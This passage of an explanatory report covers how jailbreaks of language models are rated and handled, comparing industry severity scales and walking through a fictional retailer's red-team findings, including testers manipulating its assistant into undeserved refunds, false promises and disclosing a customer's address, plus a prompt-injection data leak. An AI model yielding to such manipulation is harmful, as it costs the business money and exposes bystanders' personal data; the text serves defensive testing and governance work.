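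Buyers cannot use the published results to choose a model, however, because MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not name the models. The benchmark was still under development at version 0.7. MLCommons' (2026) priorities for later releases include covering every branch of its classification of attacks and publishing attack code that outsiders can check and rerun. The project may be more useful to Larkfield as an example of record-keeping. The version 0.5 white paper links test results to the activities, records and decisions called for by ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and lists a minimum set of documents for auditors.

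### The disagreement over Fable 5

These tests measure how often safeguards fail but not how much harm each failure could do. Governments and developers faced this problem in June 2026, when Fable 5 was suspended, as described earlier.

The US government treated the Amazon researchers' bypass as a reason to restrict the whole model. AI Frontiers calls it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", but adds that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in a high-risk field. Both positions can be reasonable, because whether a safeguard failed is a separate question from what the failure lets an attacker do that they could not do before. In June, nobody had an agreed way to measure that added capability.

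Anthropic treats the second question as decisive. In its view, if many widely available models can find a certain flaw in software, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can repair it. A jailbreak would be serious if it let people reliably find kinds of flaws that no other model can find. An official who has just received a report may not know which case applies. Finding out requires testing other models and tools, and the official may have to decide before anyone has done that.

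When it brought the model back, Anthropic proposed a severity scale so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since a scale that rates narrow bypasses low would make another suspension less likely. But it is not drafting the scale alone. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners helping to draft it. Amazon's researchers had originally reported the bypass.

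### How the two scales work

Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, and published it in July 2026. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that the two are strikingly similar, and that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but found no confirmation that it had contributed. Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and both score them on four axes:

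| Axis | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | From 0, nothing beyond the tools attackers already have, to 4, expert-level output with severe consequences if misused | From 0, no better than existing models and tools, to 3, about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique works on a single flaw, and more as it works on more targets and types of attack | From 0, one action or target, to 3, at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
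| Ease of use | Higher the less effort and skill with LLMs it takes to turn the technique into an attack | From 0, a skilled person has to steer it, to 3, a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and full marks if it is public or nearly so | From 0, heavy spending or privileged access, to 3, anyone can look it up |

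Capability gain, the first axis, depends on skill in cybersecurity, while ease of use, the third, depends on skill with language models. A jailbreak that produces work impressive to professional hackers but takes an LLM expert all day to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of use. Anthropic also lowers the capability gain score when the output is unreliable. If a jailbroken model reports 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the judgement to pick out those two.

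Anthropic adds up the scores and turns the total into a level from CJS-0, "Informational", to CJS-4, "Critical". Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so nobody should average the levels or treat two Medium findings as equal to a Critical one. Reviewers may not lower the resulting level, but they may raise it, for example if developers have no quick way to fix the problem, the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others, or a single output is alarming enough by itself.

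If the score for capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however easy and widespread the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Jailbreaking a model to find it today gives zero capability gain because every security scanner detects it.

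Two of the Forum's axes, capability gain and breadth, make up the severity of a jailbreak, and the two kinds of ease make up its likelihood. Both go into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits that rating in both directions, so an easy technique that gives attackers nothing new cannot be rated high. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals can already buy this as a service, so a jailbreak that offers the same scores zero unless it produces a better attack than the ones for sale.

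The Forum says a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that ordinary measures apply to it, such as the platform's own policies and the usual security ratings. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework until then.

Severity scales measure different things. 0DIN, a programme that pays people for reporting jailbreaks, scores them out of 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out the formula with an example. The score is ten times a weighted average of four shares: companies affected (25%), models affected (15%), range of subjects (30%) and quality of the output (30%). A technique that works at three of five companies, on seven of ten models and for two of three subjects, with output of 80% quality, scores 6.95.

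None of the four terms in 0DIN's formula measures what an attacker gains over existing tools, so the technique in this example could score almost 7 out of 10 on that formula and zero on both of the other scales.

### Objections to scoring

The moving baseline is the weakest part of both scales. It makes sense for a single jailbreak, because a technique that gives criminals only what they can already buy adds little danger. It works less well across the whole industry. FAR.AI found that attackers could break Grok 4.5 for $58. If other models with weak safeguards count as existing tools, a jailbreak of a well-defended model scores lower because a competitor's defences are poor, and every new weak model lowers the scores further. Before writing its framework, the Frontier Model Forum warned in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which covers model risks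 in general, that moving baselines may let risk creep upwards. It left the choice of baseline as an open question.

One remedy would be to publish two ratings, one measured against today's tools and one against the tools available on a fixed date. Log4Shell would then keep its old rating next to the new one, and readers could see how much of the fall came from the change in baseline.

A second objection is to Anthropic's discovery axis, which gives a technique zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique could meet both conditions, and the reporter's silence would not stop someone else from finding it. The Forum's axis is based only on what the attacker needs, which seems sounder.

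Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and helps companies decide what to repair first. Critics have objected for years that many high-scoring flaws are never exploited, while attackers constantly exploit some with moderate scores. In response, specialists developed EPSS, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, and SSVC, which replaces the score with a short series of questions that lead to a decision. Resilient Cyber draws on all three systems but still favours a shared scale for jailbreaks. It sees Anthropic's proposal as a sign that the leading AI companies now accept the need for one.

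The strongest case for a severity scale is that it helps people communicate. A government official who is told that a jailbreak is "CJS-3", rather than "serious", can ask about the rating on each axis. But the rating is useful only if different people would give the same jailbreak the same one. FAR.AI's experts had written instructions and practice examples, and had to decide only whether an answer counted as jailbroken. Their agreement reached 0.80 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Four graded judgements, one of them about every tool on the market, are likely to produce more disagreement.

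### Six refunds in 300 conversations

Larkfield's testers now test the refund rule. In 6 of 300 conversations, they persuade the assistant to grant a refund although the photograph shows no damage. The requirement allowed at most three, so the assistant has failed. The observed rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between about 1% and 4%.

This finding is a CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. A refund for an intact lamp gives no one any ability to attack computer systems, so the scoring stops at the first axis. The finding also rates zero under the Forum's framework. Both ratings are correct, because neither scale measures losses like Larkfield's, but a supplier could mislead a customer by reporting that testers had found "no jailbreaks above severity zero".

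Larkfield needs to know what the finding could cost, and it can't work that out from the 2% alone. Suppose the testers tried 100 approaches in three conversations each. The six refunds might have come from six approaches that each worked once, or from two approaches that worked every time. The average is the same, but in the second case anyone who reads about either approach on a forum has a nearly reliable way to get money.

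With the figures used earlier, about 100 customers a month try to manipulate the assistant. If 2% succeed, Larkfield loses two refunds of 45 euros each, or 90 euros a month. If all 100 learned one of the approaches that always work, the loss would be 4,500 euros a month, though the refund tool's limits would still cap the total.

Some of this money is at risk without any jailbreak. Judged by capability gain, manipulating the assistant adds little if a photograph of somebody else's broken lamp works just as well. Larkfield should be careful with this argument, because it could use each weakness to excuse the other and fix neither.

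### What a deployer's scale should measure

Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the consequences of a jailbreak depend on what the safeguards were meant to prevent. A shop's safeguards are meant to protect its money, its customers' data and the accuracy of what it tells people, so Larkfield's severity scale has to start from those. It also has to account for who is harmed, whether Larkfield can undo the harm, and how easily other people could repeat the jailbreak.

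Larkfield could define four levels by the harm that remains possible with the limits in the code working:

- **Low:** embarrassment, or a loss too small to notice.
- **Medium:** a loss that the code limits, or a false statement that a customer might rely on.
- **High:** harm to a customer or an outsider, or a loss without a limit.
- **Critical:** harm at the high level that one person can cause many times before anybody notices.

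The other two scales add up scores, so they may rate a trivial fault that anyone can trigger the same as a serious one that takes some effort. These levels avoid that problem by not summing scores. Larkfield can borrow Anthropic's rule that the first rating is a minimum, and raise the rating if the testers found an approach that works nearly every time.

Suppose the testers also recorded three other findings in similar sets of 300 conversations:

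| Finding | Successes in 300 | Possible harm | Can Larkfield undo it? | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant insults Larkfield | 21 | An embarrassing screenshot | No | Low |
| It refunds an item without visible damage | 6 | Up to 200 euros per customer in 90 days | Partly, since the log keeps the photograph | Medium |
| It promises a 60-day return period | 4 | Late returns that Larkfield may have to accept | Only if it corrects the promise in time | Medium |
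| It reads out another customer's address | 1 | A stranger learns where somebody lives | No | High |

Ranking the findings by success rate would put the insults first and the disclosed address last. The disclosure is the most serious finding even though it happened only once, because it harmed someone outside the conversation and cannot be undone. It would be rated critical if the testers could repeat it with successive order numbers. The change to the look-up tool's code described earlier would prevent the disclosure altogether.

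If two approaches produced all six refunds, the refund finding should move up to high. The evidence for a rating therefore has to include the number of successes for each approach as well as the total. It also helps to record how many messages each success took, since getting a refund on the second message takes much less patience than getting it on the twentieth.

Such ratings go out of date for the same reason as Anthropic's. If Larkfield raises the refund limit from 200 to 500 euros, the same six conversations put two and a half times as much money at risk, even though the model's behaviour has not changed. Each rating should therefore record the model's settings and the limits in force, as well as the date and versions already in the test evidence.

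## From a test finding to a decision in the deploying organisation

The six undeserved refunds in 300 conversations broke Larkfield's requirement. Larkfield now has to record the finding, reproduce it, rate it and give it to someone with the power to decide what to do about it. After the decision, the testers have to check that it worked.

The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires most of these steps in general terms. An organisation that fails to meet a requirement must correct the failure, deal with the consequences, find the cause, look for similar failures elsewhere and check that the correction worked. It must keep evidence of what happened and what it did. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the standard's full text. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the same document, ISO/IEC's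 *Information technology* (2023), as a European standard without changes.

The standard covers every kind of AI and gives no procedure for jailbreaks. Its examples of AI-specific security threats are attacks that corrupt training data, copy a model or extract the data behind it. Larkfield has to work out the details itself.

### What the record contains

Someone who was not present should be able to repeat the test from the record. For the refund finding it might look like this:

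| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Rule broken | Refund condition 2, a photograph that shows the damage |
| Requirement broken | At most 3 refunds without visible damage in 300 conversations |
| Result | 6 refunds, with the number of successes for each of the 100 approaches |
| Setup | Versions of the model and system prompt, reasoning setting, refund limits, test accounts, website chat |
| Evidence | Transcripts, photographs, tool calls, graders' verdicts |
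| Possible harm | Up to 200 euros per customer in 90 days |
| Who knows | The testers, Larkfield and Tessel; nothing published |
| Owner | Petra Hauser, head of customer service; decision due within five working days |

The rule and the requirement need separate entries because each of the six refunds broke the rule, while the requirement was broken only by their total. If the testers had obtained only two refunds, the assistant would have met the requirement, but both refunds would still belong in the record.

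People reporting a flaw most often leave out the setup. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location, which can affect the applicable law. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text field. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only two of the forms have a field for this. Larkfield needs that field too, because the fix for a jailbreak that is already on a forum can't wait for the next release.

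The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. A longer form saves the recipient time but discourages people from filling it in. Larkfield pays its testers, so it can insist on a complete record. A customer who reports a false promise should only have to describe what happened, and an employee can add the rest from the logs. Larkfield should limit access to the transcripts, since they show how to get money out of the assistant.

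### Reproducing and rating the finding

A model can answer the same message differently each time, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Larkfield's record shows that approach 41 succeeded in all three of its conversations and that three other approaches succeeded once each. The testers run each of the four another 20 times on the same versions. Approach 41 works 17 times, one of the others works once, and the remaining two fail every time.

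Larkfield should not delete the two approaches that failed in the rerun. An approach that works one time in ten would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 failures don't show that an approach never works. For approach 41, the 17 successes in 20 are a better estimate of its success rate than the original three in three. The testers chose it for the rerun because it had succeeded, and choosing that way makes it more likely that they picked an approach that had been lucky.

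The finding started at medium on Larkfield's severity scale because the code caps the loss, but it now rises to high because one approach works nearly every time. The rerun also shows a fault in the requirement. If approach 41 had produced the only three refunds, the assistant would have met the threshold and gone live, even though that approach could get a refund nearly every time.

### Who may decide what

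ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority and to tell the organisation who holds them. It leaves the choice of roles to each organisation, and suggests areas that may need one, such as security, privacy, human oversight and relations with suppliers. Larkfield could divide the work like this:

| Role | At Larkfield | May | May not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business owner | Petra Hauser, head of customer service | Change rules and requirements, stop a release, switch off a function | Accept the remaining risk |
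| Builder | Tessel's head of engineering | Propose and make repairs | Close a finding |
| Tester | An outside specialist hired by Larkfield | Record findings, confirm or reject a repair | Decide whether a risk is worth taking |
| Security | The IT manager | Switch off a tool immediately during an attack | Switch it back on alone |
| Legal | The company's lawyer | Decide whether a law or contract requires a notice | Overrule a decision to switch something off |
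| Risk acceptor | Wim Claes, finance director | Accept a limited loss to Larkfield in writing | Accept harm to customers |

The standard does settle one of these powers by requiring "designated management" to approve both the plan for treating risks and the acceptance of whatever risk remains. Hauser would be the wrong person for this, because every automatic refund saves her department work while any loss comes out of somebody else's budget. In a small company one person may hold several of these roles, but the person who wants the release should still not be the one who accepts its risks.

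Claes also needs a limit that the company set before it had a finding to argue about. The standard calls for criteria that distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and NIST similarly ties the amount of risk management to an organisation's risk tolerance. Larkfield might let Claes accept expected losses of up to 500 euros a month and have him refer anything larger to the managing director. He can't accept the risk behind the disclosed address from the same round of tests, whatever the expected loss. A customer whose address the assistant reads to a stranger has not agreed to that risk, and Larkfield can't accept it for her.

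### Why testers should not report to the builder

Tessel earns money when the assistant goes live and pays for the repairs when it fails a test, which can affect the results even if its engineers are honest. They may test mainly the attacks they have already defended against, or close a finding because the failure did not recur on a second try. If the tester works for Tessel's head of engineering, Larkfield may never learn of these choices.

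ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to choose auditors in a way that keeps audits objective and impartial, and to report the results to the relevant managers. That clause covers audits of the management system, and the standard has no equivalent for red-teamers, but they face the same conflict of interest. The standard's guidance on raising concerns recommends a channel that offers confidentiality or anonymity, is open to contractors as well as employees, protects people from reprisals, and has qualified staff with the power to investigate. If Larkfield opened such a channel to its supplier's staff, a programmer who knew about a weakness that Tessel had not reported could tell Larkfield directly.

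The people who wrote the refund tool know better than an outside tester where it might break. Tessel should therefore run its own tests first, help the outside tester understand the system, and receive every transcript. But to keep the testing independent, the tester sends findings to Larkfield and Tessel at the same time, and Tessel can't mark them as solved.

### The possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
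| --- | --- | --- |
| Reword the rule | Careful readers disagree about whether the application broke it | One manager counts a faint scratch as damage and another does not |
| Tighten the requirement | The application could pass despite a serious weakness | One approach may work every time within the limit of three refunds |
| Change a system control | The harm requires a tool, and code can limit the tool | The look-up tool should open only the customer's own orders |
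| Ask the model developer for a fix | The developer's own safeguard failed | The assistant writes malware |
| Accept the residual risk | The loss is small and limited, falls on the organisation, and would cost more to prevent | An occasional undeserved refund of 45 euros |
| Withhold or withdraw the application | The harm is serious and nothing else will limit it in time | The refund tool ignores its own limit |

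A finding often needs more than one of these decisions. Rewording is the most open to abuse, because Larkfield could make all six refunds legitimate by deleting the photograph condition. It should do that only if it is willing to refund every customer who reports damage without a photograph.

An organisation can withdraw part of an application. ISO/IEC 42001's guidance on planning for failures includes returning to an earlier version and turning off individual features. Larkfield could turn off automatic refunds for damage and keep parcel tracking running, but only if Tessel has already built a switch for that.

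An unanswered finding has the same practical effect as an accepted risk, except that nobody has examined the risk or signed for it. This is why the record includes a five-day date.

### The refund decision and its retest

On the day the testers confirm approach 41, Hauser has the assistant send all damage claims to employees. Tessel suggests adding a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to insist on visible damage. This would be quick and cheap, but the decision would still be made by a model that the testers had already manipulated.

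Hauser chooses a change to the system instead. A second model will receive only the photograph and the name of the product, and the refund tool will pay only if this model also finds damage. Otherwise the claim goes to an employee. Customers' messages never reach the second model, so they cannot directly affect its assessment. But a photograph can contain text, so the testers have to attack this check as well.

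She also tightens the requirement. When an approach succeeds once, testers must now repeat it 20 more times, and it may succeed in at most two of those repeats. An approach that works half the time would almost never stay within that limit. One that works one time in five would do so about 21% of the time, which Hauser considers tolerable while the tool caps the loss.

Tessel needs two weeks. The outside tester then repeats the original 300 conversations, runs approach 41 and rewordings of it 60 times, tries new approaches against the photograph check, and submits 1,000 genuine claims. The rewordings are there because a narrow repair may block the exact messages in the record and nothing else. The results are:

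- The original 300 conversations produce one undeserved refund, and the approach behind it works once in 20 repeats.
- Approach 41 never works in 60 attempts, which rules out a success rate above about 5%.
- The new approaches produce no refund.
- The assistant wrongly refuses 9 of the 1,000 genuine claims, below the limit of 12. The photograph check sends another 52 to an employee, and those customers wait longer but do not lose their refund.

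The assistant passes. One refund in 300 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%, which at 100 attempts a month would cost Larkfield roughly 70 euros. Claes signs for it:

> Larkfield accepts undeserved damage refunds of up to 200 euros a month until 30 June. The acceptance ends early if losses exceed that amount, the refund limit rises, or the model changes.<br>
> Wim Claes, finance director

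Larkfield can enforce the 200-euro condition only if it can detect the losses, but a successful trick looks like an ordinary refund in the accounts. An employee therefore checks 50 randomly chosen photographs from paid claims each month. Hauser turns automatic refunds back on, and the tester closes the finding and adds the conversations from it to the set Larkfield keeps for later tests.

### When a customer finds the weakness first

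Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a condition that allows an application to break a policy, and an incident as a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Approach 41 was a flaw while only testers used it. If a customer had found it first, it would have been an incident, and Larkfield would have had to act before it understood the cause.

Suppose the assistant normally pays about 12 damage refunds a day, and an alert one Saturday shows 31 by noon. The IT manager switches off automatic refunds and preserves the logs, which, under ISO/IEC 42001, organisations should keep at least while a system is in use. Employees then search for conversations that resemble each other, and the tester tries to reproduce them. The case then gets a record, a rating and an owner, just as a test finding would.

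Larkfield can add up the known losses from the record but can't calculate a success rate to compare with the test, in which six of 300 attempts succeeded. The logs may contain 19 suspicious refunds, but nobody knows how many customers tried and gave up, or how many succeeded without looking suspicious.

An alert is also poor evidence against any particular customer. A carrier may have dropped a pallet of lamps on Friday, in which case most of the 31 claims are honest. An employee has to read each conversation and apply the rule against manipulating the assistant before Larkfield warns anyone or closes an account. The repair doesn't depend on whether the customer meant to cheat.

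The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates the three activities in its title and warns that confusing them leads to systems that do none of them well. The Forum wrote it for the largest AI developers, but the distinction is also useful to a shop. Response is stopping the payments on Saturday. Reporting is the formal notice that the lawyer sends to an authority if the law requires one. Sharing would be Tessel warning the other shops that use its assistant.

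The Forum also notes that a duty to report does not give an organisation the ability to respond, and it recommends written procedures and rehearsed escalation. Larkfield could easily check whether anyone can reach the refund switch on a Saturday. The Forum objects that short reporting deadlines can lead to unreliable reports by requiring a finished analysis of the cause too early. Larkfield can reduce that problem by reporting only what it knows at first, such as the time, the amounts and the function it turned off, and sending the cause later.

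Affected customers also need to be told. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a plan for communicating incidents to the system's users, and notes that laws or contracts may determine which incidents must be reported, how quickly, and what the notice must include. If the assistant had read out an address, the person most affected would be the customer who lives there, who took no part in the conversation and would not otherwise find out.

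### When to run old tests again

A finding stays closed only while the conditions of its retest hold. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. For an LLM application, at least three kinds of event should count as significant changes, including one that does not change the application itself.

A model update from Orrin Labs may improve the model overall and still undo a repair, because the new version can answer the same message differently. Larkfield should rerun the whole test set, including the genuine claims, since a more cautious model might refuse more of them. If Orrin Labs keeps the old version available for a while, Tessel can test the new one before switching.

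A new tool may increase the harm from an old finding even if the model behaves exactly as before. Larkfield rated the false promise of a 60-day return period medium because an employee could still correct it. If Tessel gives the assistant a tool that issues return labels, the customer could send the parcel back before an employee notices the mistake. The old findings therefore need to be rated again as well as retested.

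A newly published jailbreak gives attackers a technique that the testers did not know, even though neither the model nor the application has changed. Tessel should try it on each of the assistant's rules, both alone and combined with approaches that failed before.

Larkfield also needs to retest on a fixed schedule, because developers can adjust classifiers without releasing a new model and it may not hear of the change. Retesting every old finding monthly, with five conversations for each, would take 200 conversations for 40 findings. That is enough to notice when an old approach works reliably again. It will not discover new approaches, so Larkfield still needs the outside tester.

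### Reporting a jailbreak to the model developer

The refund finding concerns Larkfield's own rule, so Orrin Labs could do little with it. If a tester with Orrin Labs' permission had obtained working malware from the assistant, the finding would belong with Orrin Labs as the developer, because its safeguard had failed and other customers would face the same weakness.

Whether a model developer will deal with a reported jailbreak depends on the company. Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, reported in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted into the programme, sign a non-disclosure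 agreement and have their submissions graded by criteria the developer does not show them. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss even fixed jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent.

Anthropic also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, this programme pays nothing but is much more open. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers.

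Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their security reporting programmes. Longpre and colleagues describe Google slightly more favourably, saying that its programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines and do not suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

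Their main complaint is about how developers handle the reports they receive. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release and knows people at others. In its experience, the companies listen but dispute the severity of a finding, set the date of any repair themselves and do not promise to act. Both men have an interest in better treatment for people who report jailbreaks, and they give no figures for how often developers respond this way. But the conflict of interest they describe is real, because a developer that rates a jailbreak as severe is admitting that its own safeguards failed.

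The dispute over Fable 5 shows how hard such a rating is to check from outside. Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced "entirely benign responses" or minor findings. That may have been correct, since the company also reported that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. But Anthropic was judging its own model, which the government had restricted. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic later acknowledged that the industry has no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks.

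Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to sign off on any decision to overrule the expert. In the longer term, they propose a clearing house that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and keep the reports secret for a limited period while developers make repairs, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for ordinary software since 1988. Larkfield can introduce appeals at once. If Hauser lowers a tester's rating, the tester should be able to take the case to Claes.

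Reports also tend to stop at the first developer that receives them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, although the same jailbreak may work on several models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share information on weaknesses such as jailbreaks. It says this has led to concrete improvements but publishes no numbers. The agreement covers only the most serious risks, and a company like Tessel would not receive warnings under it.

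Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to spare reporters from submitting the same problem repeatedly. It has six required questions, and a single report can go to several developers, security bodies and databases. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and they warn that it does not produce the reports that regulators require.

Before a tester sends anything to a bounty programme, Larkfield's lawyer should read the non-disclosure terms. A tester who signs them too early might not be allowed to warn the developer of Tessel's reserve model, or perhaps even Larkfield. The tester should therefore report to Larkfield and Tessel first, and the test contract should require this.

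Larkfield also can't let its decision wait for Orrin Labs' repair, because it doesn't control when that will happen. Hauser can report the malware finding, ask for an answer within 14 days and have Tessel block every reply that contains code in the meantime. A shop assistant has no reason to write code, so the block would have almost no effect on honest customers, and Larkfield can keep it in place whatever Orrin Labs decides.

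## Dividing responsibility for model behaviour between developers and deployers

Larkfield could fix the refund weakness without Orrin Labs because Tessel could change the refund tool. If the only fix had been to retrain the model, Hauser could have reported the weakness and switched something off, but then she would have had to wait. To divide responsibility sensibly, the three companies have to start with whether each can inspect a layer, change it, or notice that it has failed.

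| Layer | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who is likely to see it fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training | Orrin Labs (the others can only test what the model writes) | Orrin Labs | Tessel or Larkfield, in the conversations |
| Orrin Labs' classifiers | Orrin Labs | Orrin Labs | Tessel, when they block honest customers |
| System prompt | Tessel and Larkfield | Tessel, on Larkfield's instructions | Larkfield, when a customer complains |
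| Refund tool | Tessel | Tessel | Larkfield, in its accounts |
| Order records | Larkfield | Larkfield | The customer whose address a stranger received |

In most rows, one company can change the layer but the other is the first to see it fail. Every conversation passes through Orrin Labs' API, but Orrin Labs cannot tell a refund for an intact lamp from any other refund. Larkfield can see that money is missing but cannot change the model. Contracts between them therefore need to require sharing information as well as fixing failures.

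### Three forms of supply

Larkfield bought a finished product. It could instead have written the assistant itself on Orrin Labs' API, or downloaded an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) and run it on its own servers. Each step gives Larkfield more of the work:

| Task | Finished product | Model through an API | Open-weight model on Larkfield's servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
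| Safety training | Orrin Labs | Orrin Labs | The model's developer, until Larkfield retrains the model |
| Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Orrin Labs, plus any that Tessel adds | Orrin Labs, plus any that Larkfield adds | Larkfield |
| System prompt, tools and limits in code | Tessel | Larkfield | Larkfield |
| Tests before each release | Tessel and Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield |
| Choice of model version | Tessel, among those Orrin Labs still offers | Larkfield, among those Orrin Labs still offers | Larkfield |
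| Refund rules, purposes and order records | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield |

Using the API makes Larkfield its own application builder. The requirement on the refund tool, which belonged to Tessel's head of engineering, needs a new owner. Larkfield also holds the API account, so if Orrin Labs suspends the account for a shopper's behaviour, nobody else can get the suspension resolved.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the Coalition for Secure AI wrote under the standards body OASIS Open, gives a customer who hosts an open-weight model complete responsibility for its safety and security. Larkfield, a retailer that hosts such a model, gains control over when the model changes. But if somebody publishes a jailbreak for that model, the developer can't repair the copy on Larkfield's server. Larkfield has to notice the news, install a newer version if there is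 one, and rerun all its tests. Larkfield can also inspect the model's weights, but this would not show it why the assistant refunded a lamp.

Larkfield is responsible for the bottom row whatever it buys. Microsoft divides responsibility the same way for its own products, which range from finished Copilot assistants to rented servers for a customer's own model. Even with a managed service, the customer manages how people use it and secures the data. A shop with no security specialists can realistically carry out its share only if it buys a finished product and checks that the supplier carries out the rest.

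### The idea borrowed from cloud computing

This way of dividing responsibility comes from cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Firms moving to the cloud were at first unsure who was liable for a breach. According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from a security company, the industry settled on a split in which the provider secures the cloud itself, including the buildings, the machines and the software that divides the machines among customers. Customers secure what they put in it, including their data, passwords and settings. The customer's share is largest with rented infrastructure, smaller with a ready-made platform, and smallest with finished software.

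Manral (2023) applied these three levels to language models early on in *Generative AI*, a post for the Cloud Security Alliance. He left application security and much of the prompt filtering to the customer even for finished software, where the customer never sees the model. CoSAI makes the provider of a finished product responsible for its design and safety systems, and leaves the customer to configure it and set the business rules. The difference would decide who had to deal with approach 41. CoSAI's version is sounder, because Larkfield can't install a filter inside a product whose code it can't access.

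The Alliance has since moved from a diagram to a long checklist. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) distinguishes five roles, and each has its own guidelines:

- The model provider trains and distributes the model (Orrin Labs).
- The orchestrated service provider runs a platform that connects models to a company's systems (Tessel, if it built that part itself).
- The application provider builds what the end user sees (Tessel).
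- The AI customer uses the service and has to control the risks inside its own organisation (Larkfield).
- The cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure underneath.

*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the current edition of the matrix, which has 247 controls, each with an owner. Thirteen of them are in a model security domain that includes prompt injection. Suppliers can use the accompanying 320-question questionnaire to assess themselves, and customers can use it to assess suppliers. Larkfield could send it to Tessel and would learn a good deal from the questions Tessel left blank. The answers would still be Tessel's own account, though the Alliance also runs a higher certification level with an outside audit.

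CoSAI's framework is closer to what Larkfield needs because it aims to name exactly one accountable party for each component. Its five layers are business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. CoSAI added the model provider layer because cloud schemes had no place for the company that trained the model. In *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?*, CoSAI calls this omission a consistent blind spot.

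CoSAI's worked example is a prompt injection that gets a customer-facing chatbot to expose personal data from a connected database. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud provider is responsible for keeping one customer's systems apart from another's. The application developer is responsible for guardrails, input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot could reach and prepared for incidents. CoSAI wants the parties to ask "which layer's controls failed, and who owns remediation for each?"

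This way of dividing responsibility works well for the case in which Larkfield's assistant read out a stranger's address. The most important failure was that Tessel built a look-up tool that opens any record. Larkfield relied on a sentence in the system prompt instead of an access rule. Orrin Labs' model gave way to persuasion, as all models sometimes do, and the infrastructure was not at fault.

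CoSAI doesn't always follow its own rule, however. For applications built on a platform, it marks responsibility for retrieved documents as "Shared". It also rates autonomy from 0 to 5, and at levels 4 and 5 the supplier of the agent software shares accountability with the application developer. Larkfield's assistant pays refunds on its own and passes exceptions to employees, which matches level 4, so CoSAI names two accountable parties where a single one would be most useful. If Tessel wrote the agent software itself, it holds both roles. If it bought the software, its contract with the supplier has to settle who is accountable.

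### The British code and the European standard

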